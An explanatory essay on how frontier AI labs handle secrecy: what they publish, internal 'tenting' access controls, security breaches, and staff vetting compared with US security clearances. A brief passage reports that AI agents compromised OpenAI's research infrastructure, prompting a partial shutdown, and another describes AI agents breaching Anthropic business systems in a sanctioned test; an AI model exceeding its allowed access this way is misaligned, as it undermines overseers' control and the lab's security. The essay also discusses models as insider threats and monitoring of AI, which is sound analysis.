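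Companies publish little about what happens once people use their models. Only 4% of the corporate papers covered high-stakes topics such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, or models that flatter and persuade. Eight corporate papers covered misinformation, compared with 53 from universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a belief among researchers that the greatest danger is in the model itself. Limited access to evidence may be a third cause. Academics have no product to defend, yet only 6% of their papers covered these topics, and companies rarely release their records of how people use the models.

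Open-weight releases are another form of publication. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2, and Google has the Gemma family. Anyone can run and modify these models, which a paper alone does not allow. Releasing the weights does not disclose the training data, though. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 on the transparency index, below the overall mean, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81.

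### The disclosures of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI began publishing figures about its own research that outsiders had not expected. The first set, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), came out on September 6 and concerned progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI services a day at customer prices. The research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. People still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

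OpenAI disclosed some unflattering information, including that on July 20 it had shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also showed that safety restrictions slowed its research less than one might assume. In one week of August, after it tightened the rules for its Astra model, the computing power devoted to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, but researchers shifted capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This is useful information for a regulator who expects restrictions on one model to slow down the whole lab.

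OpenAI promised further reports even if no law required them, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". A second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). OpenAI could have left out the failures if it had wanted only to advertise its agents.

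Four days later OpenAI published its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that each lab could commit to stop at a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Labs could hardly hold one another to such a limit if they kept their losses secret.

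The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. Nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated this acceleration before the data came out.

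In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency". Such transparency was rare for 2026, but it partly restored an older practice. The GPT-3 paper plotted loss against computation, and even the GPT-4 report gave the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code.

The figures also have limits as a public measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they exclude everything a model learns after pretraining. He adds that labs split text into different units and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

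Competitors did indirectly learn something about method. Mowshowitz observes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A rival could use that to decide where to put its effort, but would still have to work out the techniques.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with Kaplan's (2026) *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which said that "labs rarely share this kind of data" and published the company's own loss curve. The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The article describes loss curves as one of a lab's most closely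 held research secrets. It also reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. McCandlish gave only an upper bound, which is much less detail than AI21 Labs had once disclosed about its own model, but it corrected a common overestimate of training compute.

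Anthropic may have shared such figures with METR, an outside evaluator, some time before it published them. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that they appeared in the unredacted version of a METR report on the company, though he said he had no inside information.

### Recipes and results

The GPT-3 paper disclosed more about its model in 2020 than readers can learn about the strongest closed models today.

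| Kind of knowledge | GPT-3, 2020 | Strongest closed models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training method | 175 billion parameters, with the number and size of the layers and the training settings | Mostly secret |
| Training data | Five sources, with the share of each | Mostly secret |
| Training compute | About 3 × 10²³ operations | Mostly secret; outside estimates and an occasional upper bound |
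| Weights | Secret | Secret |
| Capability and safety tests | Benchmark scores, a check for overlap with the training data, and a short discussion of misuse and bias | Long system cards, often hard to reproduce |
| Use and effects | Little use yet to report | Selected statistics; few raw records |
| Progress inside the lab | Loss curves for GPT-3 and smaller versions | Loss over several years, the use of AI agents in research, some incidents |

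The labs have stopped publishing the details of the methods, data and computation that another developer would need to build a similar model. They still publish many results, including some in 2026 that would have been hard to imagine in 2023.

A government guarding a military capability would probably keep those results secret. The classification order lets officials classify the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and labs publish evidence of both with each major model. In its September post, OpenAI told everyone, including foreign intelligence services, that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. A company has good reasons to announce this, because customers pay for capable models and regulators and the public want to hear about the dangers.

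The length of DeepMind's reported embargo also seems commercial. It lasts six months, while the default term for classified information is ten years. Six months may be long enough for a company to ship a product before rivals can copy the idea, but it would do little to keep a lasting military advantage from a foreign state.

The labs also follow no common rule on what to disclose. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and xAI scored 14. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how much each company cares about transparency. The comparison is imperfect because IBM does not compete at the frontier and has less to lose by being open. But Anthropic and OpenAI both compete there, and their disclosures differ too. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, along with information that OpenAI did not.

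The secrecy about methods is more ambiguous. A state worried about foreign rivals would also want to keep training methods secret, and a lab would publish as little about them whether it feared spies or competitors. Commercial secrecy differs from classification in who can end it. A defense contractor's chief scientist could not decide to publish a classified number, but Pachocki weighed the benefit to OpenAI's competitors against the benefit to safety and published the loss curve. Anthropic responded with its own twelve days later.

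## How do labs restrict access inside the company?

A lab that stops publishing a training method still employs many people who know it, and any of them could describe it to a friend or take it to a competitor. The labs have therefore also begun to limit what each employee knows. Anthropic describes many of its measures in its own reports, but most of what outsiders know about OpenAI and Meta comes from press accounts based on unnamed sources.

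### The controls, lab by lab

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "tenting", a system in which employees learn about a project only if the company has "read them into" it. SiliconANGLE's summary of the report (2025) describes barriers between teams around code, data and conversations. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025) says that while OpenAI was developing o1, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Other reported measures include fingerprint scans, systems with no connection to any outside network, and a "deny-by-default" rule that blocks internet connections unless someone has approved them.

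DeepSeek's alleged copying can't be the whole reason for these measures, though SiliconANGLE presents them as a response to it. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed the American labs. In June 2024, an OpenAI post on its research infrastructure already described a deny-by-default network rule and approval by several people for access to sensitive resources.

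Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a second Financial Times report that by November 2026 OpenAI was also closing off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Private and public meeting rooms were in separate areas with different access rules. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

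Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about its controls, but mainly about those that protect model weights. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that the company's security controls aim to prevent the theft of weights. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes two-person authorization, limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and controls on which software staff can run on their computers.

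Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists ten controls on internal access. According to a cybersecurity blog's commentary, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they include hardware security keys, hourly sign-ins for powerful cloud accounts, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, and outsiders can't tell which six have exceptions.

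The risk report also says the controls are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic may still catch some of the attackers in this second group, but it does not claim that it can, and it says no other frontier developer can either. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reaches a similar judgment about the industry, placing it at roughly level three on a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND.

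Meta's restrictions are at least partly physical. Other employees cannot enter its superintelligence lab's building in Menlo Park, California, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarizes.

Less is public about two other labs. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends a level of security for each level of dangerous capability but gives little detail about which employees can see what. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has released no details of its internal controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company asks job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container and discourages staff from naming it on LinkedIn. Those precautions concern visitors and publicity, and it is unclear whether the company also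 limits what its researchers can see of one another's work.

### Files and ideas

Most of the controls that Anthropic describes work because weights are a very large file stored in a small number of places. Limiting outgoing traffic is meant to stop a thief from copying all the weights (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the lab caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second. Copying the file would take more than eleven days, which gives the lab time to detect the theft through its monitoring. The cap would do little to protect a new training method, because a page describing it could be sent in a few thousandths of a second, and a researcher who understands the method doesn't need to send the page.

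Weights are also easier to restrict because few employees need a copy. Researchers can run, test or further train a model through software that doesn't give them access to the weights file. But they need to know a method to improve it or use it well.

| Control | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on leaks of a training method |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | A lone thief or one hijacked account is not enough | Little, once someone knows the method |
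| Limits on outgoing data | Copying takes long enough for someone to notice | Almost none, because the text is tiny |
| Approved software only | Blocks many of the tools a thief would need | Makes it harder to spy on a researcher's computer |
| Hardware keys and frequent sign-ins | A stolen password is much less useful | Protects written notes and code in the same way |
| Project tents | Fewer people have a reason to request access | Fewer people learn the method, though each of them can still repeat it |
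| Closed offices and buildings | Little, if the file is in a distant data center | Fewer people overhear a conversation or see a whiteboard |

The controls in the bottom two rows, which the press reports at OpenAI and Meta, are the most useful for protecting ideas. Anthropic's published list is strongest on protecting weights. The difference may reflect what each company chooses to make public more than what it does. A lab can describe a limit on outgoing data without revealing anything about its research, but a list of tents would show what it is working on.

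### Where the controls failed

The publicly known failures show the same division between files and ideas. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the intruder read employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public or the FBI.

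Anthropic had several lapses in the spring of 2026. In March it accidentally exposed information about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later that month it exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, unauthorized users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began offering it to a limited group of organizations.

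Anthropic's August report describes unauthorized access in the same month by contractors at companies that label data for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the company learned of this from an outside tip. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had taken weights or customer data. The public record doesn't show whether the two accounts describe the same incident. In either case, the intruders could use the model but not copy it, which was still a serious failure because Anthropic was withholding the model from the public.

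The best-documented case came in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defenses under a program that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into sales, personnel and IT systems. The agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of business systems but said Cathedral never reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

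Cathedral sells security tools, so it gains from an alarming result, and Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security. Anthropic said the startup first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting. It then found a way in through other companies' business software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post, called the findings significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

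Both sides' accounts are consistent with the weight controls having worked, but those controls did not cover the researchers' conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called the hack the scariest of that week and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both work mainly on Slack. A tent gives a project limited protection if its members discuss the work on a service that also connects to the sales department's software.

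In another case that month, the FBI announced on October 13 the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026). Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that the case showed why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. A fingerprint scanner at the front door would not have helped, because engineers are allowed in the building. Separate zones for meeting rooms might have helped, but it is unclear from the Financial Times account whether OpenAI set them up before or after the arrest.

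None of these cases involved a known theft of weights. That is some evidence that the controls work, though weaker than it looks. Cathedral reported its own break-in, and Anthropic heard about the contractors from a tipster. But a capable intelligence service that copied a model would tell nobody, and the lab might not find out for years.

### Tents and government compartments

The phrase "read in" comes from government secrecy, where an official briefs a person on a compartment and has them sign an agreement before they see anything. The experience inside OpenAI may be similar, since an engineer who walks past a closed door doesn't know what is behind it and shouldn't ask. But OpenAI's rules differ from the government's at each step.

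The first step is to draw up the access list. Under the US classification order, a special access program must normally include only a "reasonably small" number of people, and program officials decide whether each candidate needs the information. OpenAI's tents are also limited to designated people, but the press accounts do not say who designates them or by what standard. Trade secret law does not require a standard, so if OpenAI's chief executive wants to show a tented project to an investor, the company can add the investor to the list the same day.

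The access lists need to cover AI agents as well as researchers. Agents now do much of the labs' research, and the government's rules did not anticipate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could become an insider threat. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026).

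Someone then has to check the list. In government, agencies review their own special access programs every year, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office has a right of access to them. The director can bring only one other member of the office to most programs and must go alone to the most sensitive ones. Congress provides a check from outside the executive branch. The defense secretary must report to it every year on the Pentagon's special access programs and normally cannot start a new one until 30 days after notifying the defense committees. For a few programs, the secretary can waive the full report and brief only the committees' leaders.

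Each lab checks its own access list. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of its directors. It has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get. They could ask awkward questions about internal access, but their main job is to assess risk, and the company grants their own access. The chief executive is the hardest person to check. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which Mowshowitz examines in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The August report's exclusion of sophisticated insiders shows how far Anthropic is from meeting that recommendation.

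A breach has more similar consequences at labs and government agencies. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak inquiry. A government agency would also remove a leaker's access and might dismiss them, and it could refer the case for prosecution even if the information had no commercial value. Stealing a lab's trade secret can also lead to prison, but an employee who tells a reporter that morale is bad has probably broken only a contract or company policy.

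The two systems also differ in how they treat employees who object. In either one, a person can refuse to sign the agreement and stay out of the compartment, at some risk to their career. If the government denies someone a clearance, a 1995 presidential order entitles them to written reasons and an appeal. A cleared person has no such right if a program official decides they have no need to know, so on this point a federal employee may be little better off than an engineer at OpenAI. Once inside the compartment, the federal employee has a clearer advantage because they have the right to challenge a classification. A researcher in a tent who thinks a finding belongs in a safety paper can argue with a manager, but has no outside panel to appeal to if the company refuses.

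### What the tents cost

The Financial Times report of July 2025 contains one of the few public complaints about tenting from people close to a lab, which is that it sometimes made it hard for OpenAI's teams to work together. One person described an early period in which employees had access to everything or to nothing. OpenAI later became more selective, giving people access only to the parts they needed.

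Restricting access probably leads to duplicated work, though the labs have published little that would let anyone measure it. Two teams in separate tents may try the same idea without knowing it. Duplicating failed experiments is more expensive, because a successful method eventually shows up in a shared model, while a failed one may never become known outside the tent, leaving the next team to pay for the same computing again.

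Anthropic has tried to find out how much productivity it would lose under stricter isolation. *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of completed and revised safety goals, describes a small-scale imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and only limited remote connections. In May 2026, after early discussions, the company was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to test the loss of productivity, and planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. The public roadmap gives no figure for the loss. Starting with finished models makes sense because a machine that only answers requests needs far fewer connections than a team of researchers.

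Safety researchers could face some of the heaviest restrictions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that labs apply their strictest security to internal models that are more dangerous than any they sell. These include versions without safeguards and versions deliberately trained to misbehave, which are standard tools of safety research. The essay acknowledges this burden on researchers and recommends that companies survey their staff before tightening the rules. It also warns that some internal models may never go through a dangerous-capability evaluation, a problem that tents could make worse if the evaluators don't know that a model exists.

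Restricting information can keep workers from recognizing a safety problem, as happened during the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recounted in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know enough about the atomic bomb to see that they were storing material dangerously. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the risk of a chain reaction. The Army had to let Feynman explain some of the physics to the plant's staff before they could make the plant safe.

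Defenders of small circles can reply that fewer people means fewer chances of a leak. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 95% with three hundred. Shrinking the circle probably reduces the risk by less than these figures suggest, because a spy will concentrate on the ten. But ten people are much easier to warn and watch, and there are only ten to question after a leak.

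The same wartime program shows the limit of that reply. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, belonged to the theoretical group at Los Alamos that worked on its design. A stricter compartment would have kept him from learning about other people's work, but he would still have had access to his own. For an AI lab, this makes tents most worthwhile around a method that a few people can develop alone. They are harder to justify around a model's dangerous behavior, because a safety researcher elsewhere in the company may be the first to recognize the problem.

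## How do labs vet their staff?

Limiting access to a secret protects it only if the people with access are trustworthy. The labs say they screen applicants and watch for insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. They have published little about how they do either, so most of the evidence comes from hiring data, press reports and court cases.

### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

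In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits over fears of Chinese espionage. Specialist hiring has grown since. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

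The figures probably overstate how many people watch the labs' own employees. Revelio infers what people do largely from online profiles and job advertisements, and counterintelligence can include work on outside attackers. For example, Anthropic's recent opening for a threat-intelligence security engineer may deal mostly with hackers. Anthropic also grew quickly in these years, so it would have needed more security staff anyway.

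Some of the labs' security hires focus on employees. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly and monitors insider risk. Neither company has published the standard an applicant must meet.

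Former officials also hold advisory and board roles at the labs. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, and its members include the former senator Roy Blunt, the former CIA deputy director David Cohen and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA). Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These appointments are better evidence of the labs' ties to Washington than of how they vet engineers. Hiring a former CIA officer gives a lab that person's experience, but it doesn't give the lab access to the CIA's files or legal powers.

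### False identities and changed loyalties

Companies must describe their risks to investors before selling shares to the public in the United States, and Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 and later amended. In the amended filing, as Constantin quotes it, Anthropic wrote that it had been and expected to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened.

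A background check may not catch an applicant who uses a stolen identity. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a software engineer who was actually a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant passed four video interviews, and the background check found nothing because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 found out when the engineer's new laptop began loading malware. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. Meeting applicants in person and checking their documents would stop many of these schemes.

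Checks made at hiring would not stop an employee who turns against the company later. Linwei Ding joined Google as an engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centers to a personal account in 2022. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though Ding was working there while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026.

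### How the government decides on a clearance

A person can apply for a government security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company the government has approved for classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires access to secrets.

The candidate then fills in a questionnaire, which has long been Standard Form 86, though the government is phasing in a replacement. Standard Form 86 runs to more than a hundred pages and asks for about ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as details of relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and some psychiatric history. Lying on it is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

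The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most of the investigations. It runs the candidate's fingerprints through FBI records and collects credit, court and police records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them, such as neighbors and former colleagues. In early 2025 an average Top Secret case took about eight months.

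A government adjudicator judges the results against 13 guidelines, which the director of national intelligence issued in a directive that took effect in 2017. They cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- finances, criminal conduct, personal conduct and sexual behavior
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- outside activities, the handling of protected information and the misuse of computers

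Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. A large debt, for instance, counts against a candidate, but less if it came from a medical emergency and the candidate is repaying it. The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

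The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, depending on their clearance level. Under continuous vetting, computers now check their criminal, financial and other records for as long as they hold a clearance. They must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

Generally, only US citizens qualify for a security clearance. An agency can give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access to a specific project, but only for compelling reasons and only if investigators can examine the person's previous ten years. The person may see only what the United States would be willing to release to their country of citizenship. A Chinese citizen could therefore see almost nothing, even with a green card.

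| Step | US security clearance | Lab's background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A sponsor with a job that requires access to secrets | The lab, for anyone it wants to hire |
| Questions | Relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drugs, some psychiatric history | Mainly identity, right to work, education and past jobs; the lab may add conflicts of interest |
| Sources | Government and police records, credit reports, interviews | Commercial databases, public court records, references |
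| Standard | 13 published guidelines; doubt counts against the candidate | The lab's own, within the limits of employment law |
| Noncitizens | Almost always excluded | Eligible if they may work in the country |
| After hiring | Checks on the person's finances, arrests and foreign ties | Mostly monitoring of the lab's own systems and offices |
| If the answer is no | Usually written reasons and an appeal | A copy of any commercial report used, and a chance to dispute errors |
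| If the candidate lied | Possible prosecution | Usually a withdrawn offer or dismissal |

The most important difference between lab and government vetting is what each is likely to detect after hiring. A lab can see that an employee has downloaded an unusual number of files, while the government is more likely to find a motive for doing so, such as a gambling debt.

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October, and the US Department of Justice charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). According to Compton and Casiano (2026), in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*, OpenAI itself found a recording device in a room where executives discussed research, product plans and business opportunities. Prosecutors later alleged that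 the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports their further allegation that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia. These claims remain allegations.

The clearance system would have rejected the engineer at the start because of citizenship. It would also have required a cleared employee to report such contacts, though a spy would presumably not have done so. OpenAI had no ordinary way to find out who was paying for an employee's family to fly. It found the evidence by searching its own conference room.

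### What a private employer may not do

Discrimination law would be the first obstacle for a lab that wanted to copy the government's vetting process. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer with four or more workers may not reject citizens, most green card holders, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status. This protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, so a lab may refuse to sponsor any visas. But it couldn't sponsor French researchers and refuse Chinese ones, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin against any applicant. Section 1981, an older civil rights law, may also give visa holders a claim in California, where the federal appeals court has applied it to discrimination against noncitizens.

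Both of the main laws make exceptions for security requirements that come from the government, but not for a lab's own fear of spies. Title VII lets an employer turn away someone who fails a national security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. The immigration act lets an employer restrict a job by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to shut its foreign employees out of two models. Anthropic would have risked lawsuits if it had decided to do this by itself. A lab also could not require a clearance for every research job, because no agency will sponsor someone for work that involves no classified information.

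The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly reading the exceptions too broadly. It said the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying by wrongly claiming that export rules prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in February 2025, under a new administration, so a lab's legal risk depends partly on who is in office.

Labs mostly can't use lie detectors either. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or request a test. It exempts the government and some of its intelligence and defense contractors. A private employer may test an employee it reasonably suspects when investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, but it may not screen everyone.

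Labs that don't use polygraphs or similar screening may not be losing much security. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, worked through an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught. The other two spies would pass. Any screen for people as rare as spies has this problem, including one based on foreign contacts or sudden wealth.

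The rules on ordinary background checks are looser, but they still bar employers from asking many of the questions on Standard Form 86. An employer that buys a report from a screening company needs the applicant's written permission, and must show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. Employers generally may not ask about disabilities, including psychiatric conditions, before making an offer. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, most employers also cannot ask about criminal history before a conditional offer. Since 2024 the state has barred most employers from penalizing applicants for off-duty cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal clearance.

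A lab can ask every applicant about outside income and funding from foreign governments, verify identities in person, and monitor its own computers closely. But it can't search intelligence files, and the agencies that can may not share what they find. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but that some executives call the help one-sided. Former officials complained more broadly in July, telling the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

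### How many researchers are foreign nationals?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, considers the labs' vetting inadequate. The institute's *Under the Radar* says that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. It attributes the first figure to the institute's own research and gives no dataset for either.

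The best-known public count comes from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, which studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. About 63% had therefore earned it abroad, which makes the claim that over half are foreign plausible.

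But MacroPolo classified researchers by where they earned their first degree, not by citizenship. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford in 2005 may have been a US citizen for years. If a third of the researchers with Chinese first degrees had become Americans, Chinese nationals would make up about 25% of the total, half of the institute's upper figure. MacroPolo's sample also includes researchers at universities, and conference authors are not typical lab employees.

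In July 2025, the investor Deedy Das posted a leaked list of 44 members of Meta's superintelligence team and said that half of them came from China. The list covers only one team at one company, and his figure describes their origin, not their citizenship.

The institute's two numbers also look implausible together. If 55% of researchers were foreign and 50% were Chinese, about 91% of the foreign researchers would be Chinese, compared with about 60% in MacroPolo's data.

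The word "unvetted" is also misleading. Chinese researchers on work visas have passed the government's visa screening, and at least some labs run their own checks. The institute is probably right if it means that nobody has investigated these researchers as thoroughly as a security clearance requires, but the same is true of most of their American colleagues.

The labs could fairly easily show how many of their staff are foreign nationals. For each new employee, US employers must complete a form that distinguishes citizens, permanent residents and people with temporary permission to work. A lab could publish the totals without naming anyone, and add the number of Chinese nationals if it records nationality for export controls.

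### Is nationality a good test?

There is a case for concern whatever the exact percentage. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Chinese officials can put pressure on a researcher whose parents live in China, regardless of what the researcher thinks of the government. American adjudicators also take family abroad seriously, even for US citizens, but they examine each candidate and their relatives individually, and the guidelines let them conclude that the risk is small.

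A rule based on Chinese nationality would catch some risks but miss many others. The engineer in the OpenAI case is Saudi. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays a December 2 New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, that found AI companies also faced threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. Excluding all foreigners would not solve the problem either. Aldrich Ames, an American CIA officer with a clearance, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests in that time.

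Excluding foreign staff would hurt the labs, which have recruited abroad for years. Anthropic has long said in its job advertisements that it sponsors visas. Many of the people the labs would lose seem to want to stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still did.

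Suspicion can drive people away without a formal ban. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40% of the decision to Anthropic's public statements calling China an adversarial nation. He moved to a company in an allied country, but the United States lost the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China. In the 1950s it stripped Qian of his clearance on suspicion of communism, held him for five years and let him go to China, where he led the country's missile program.

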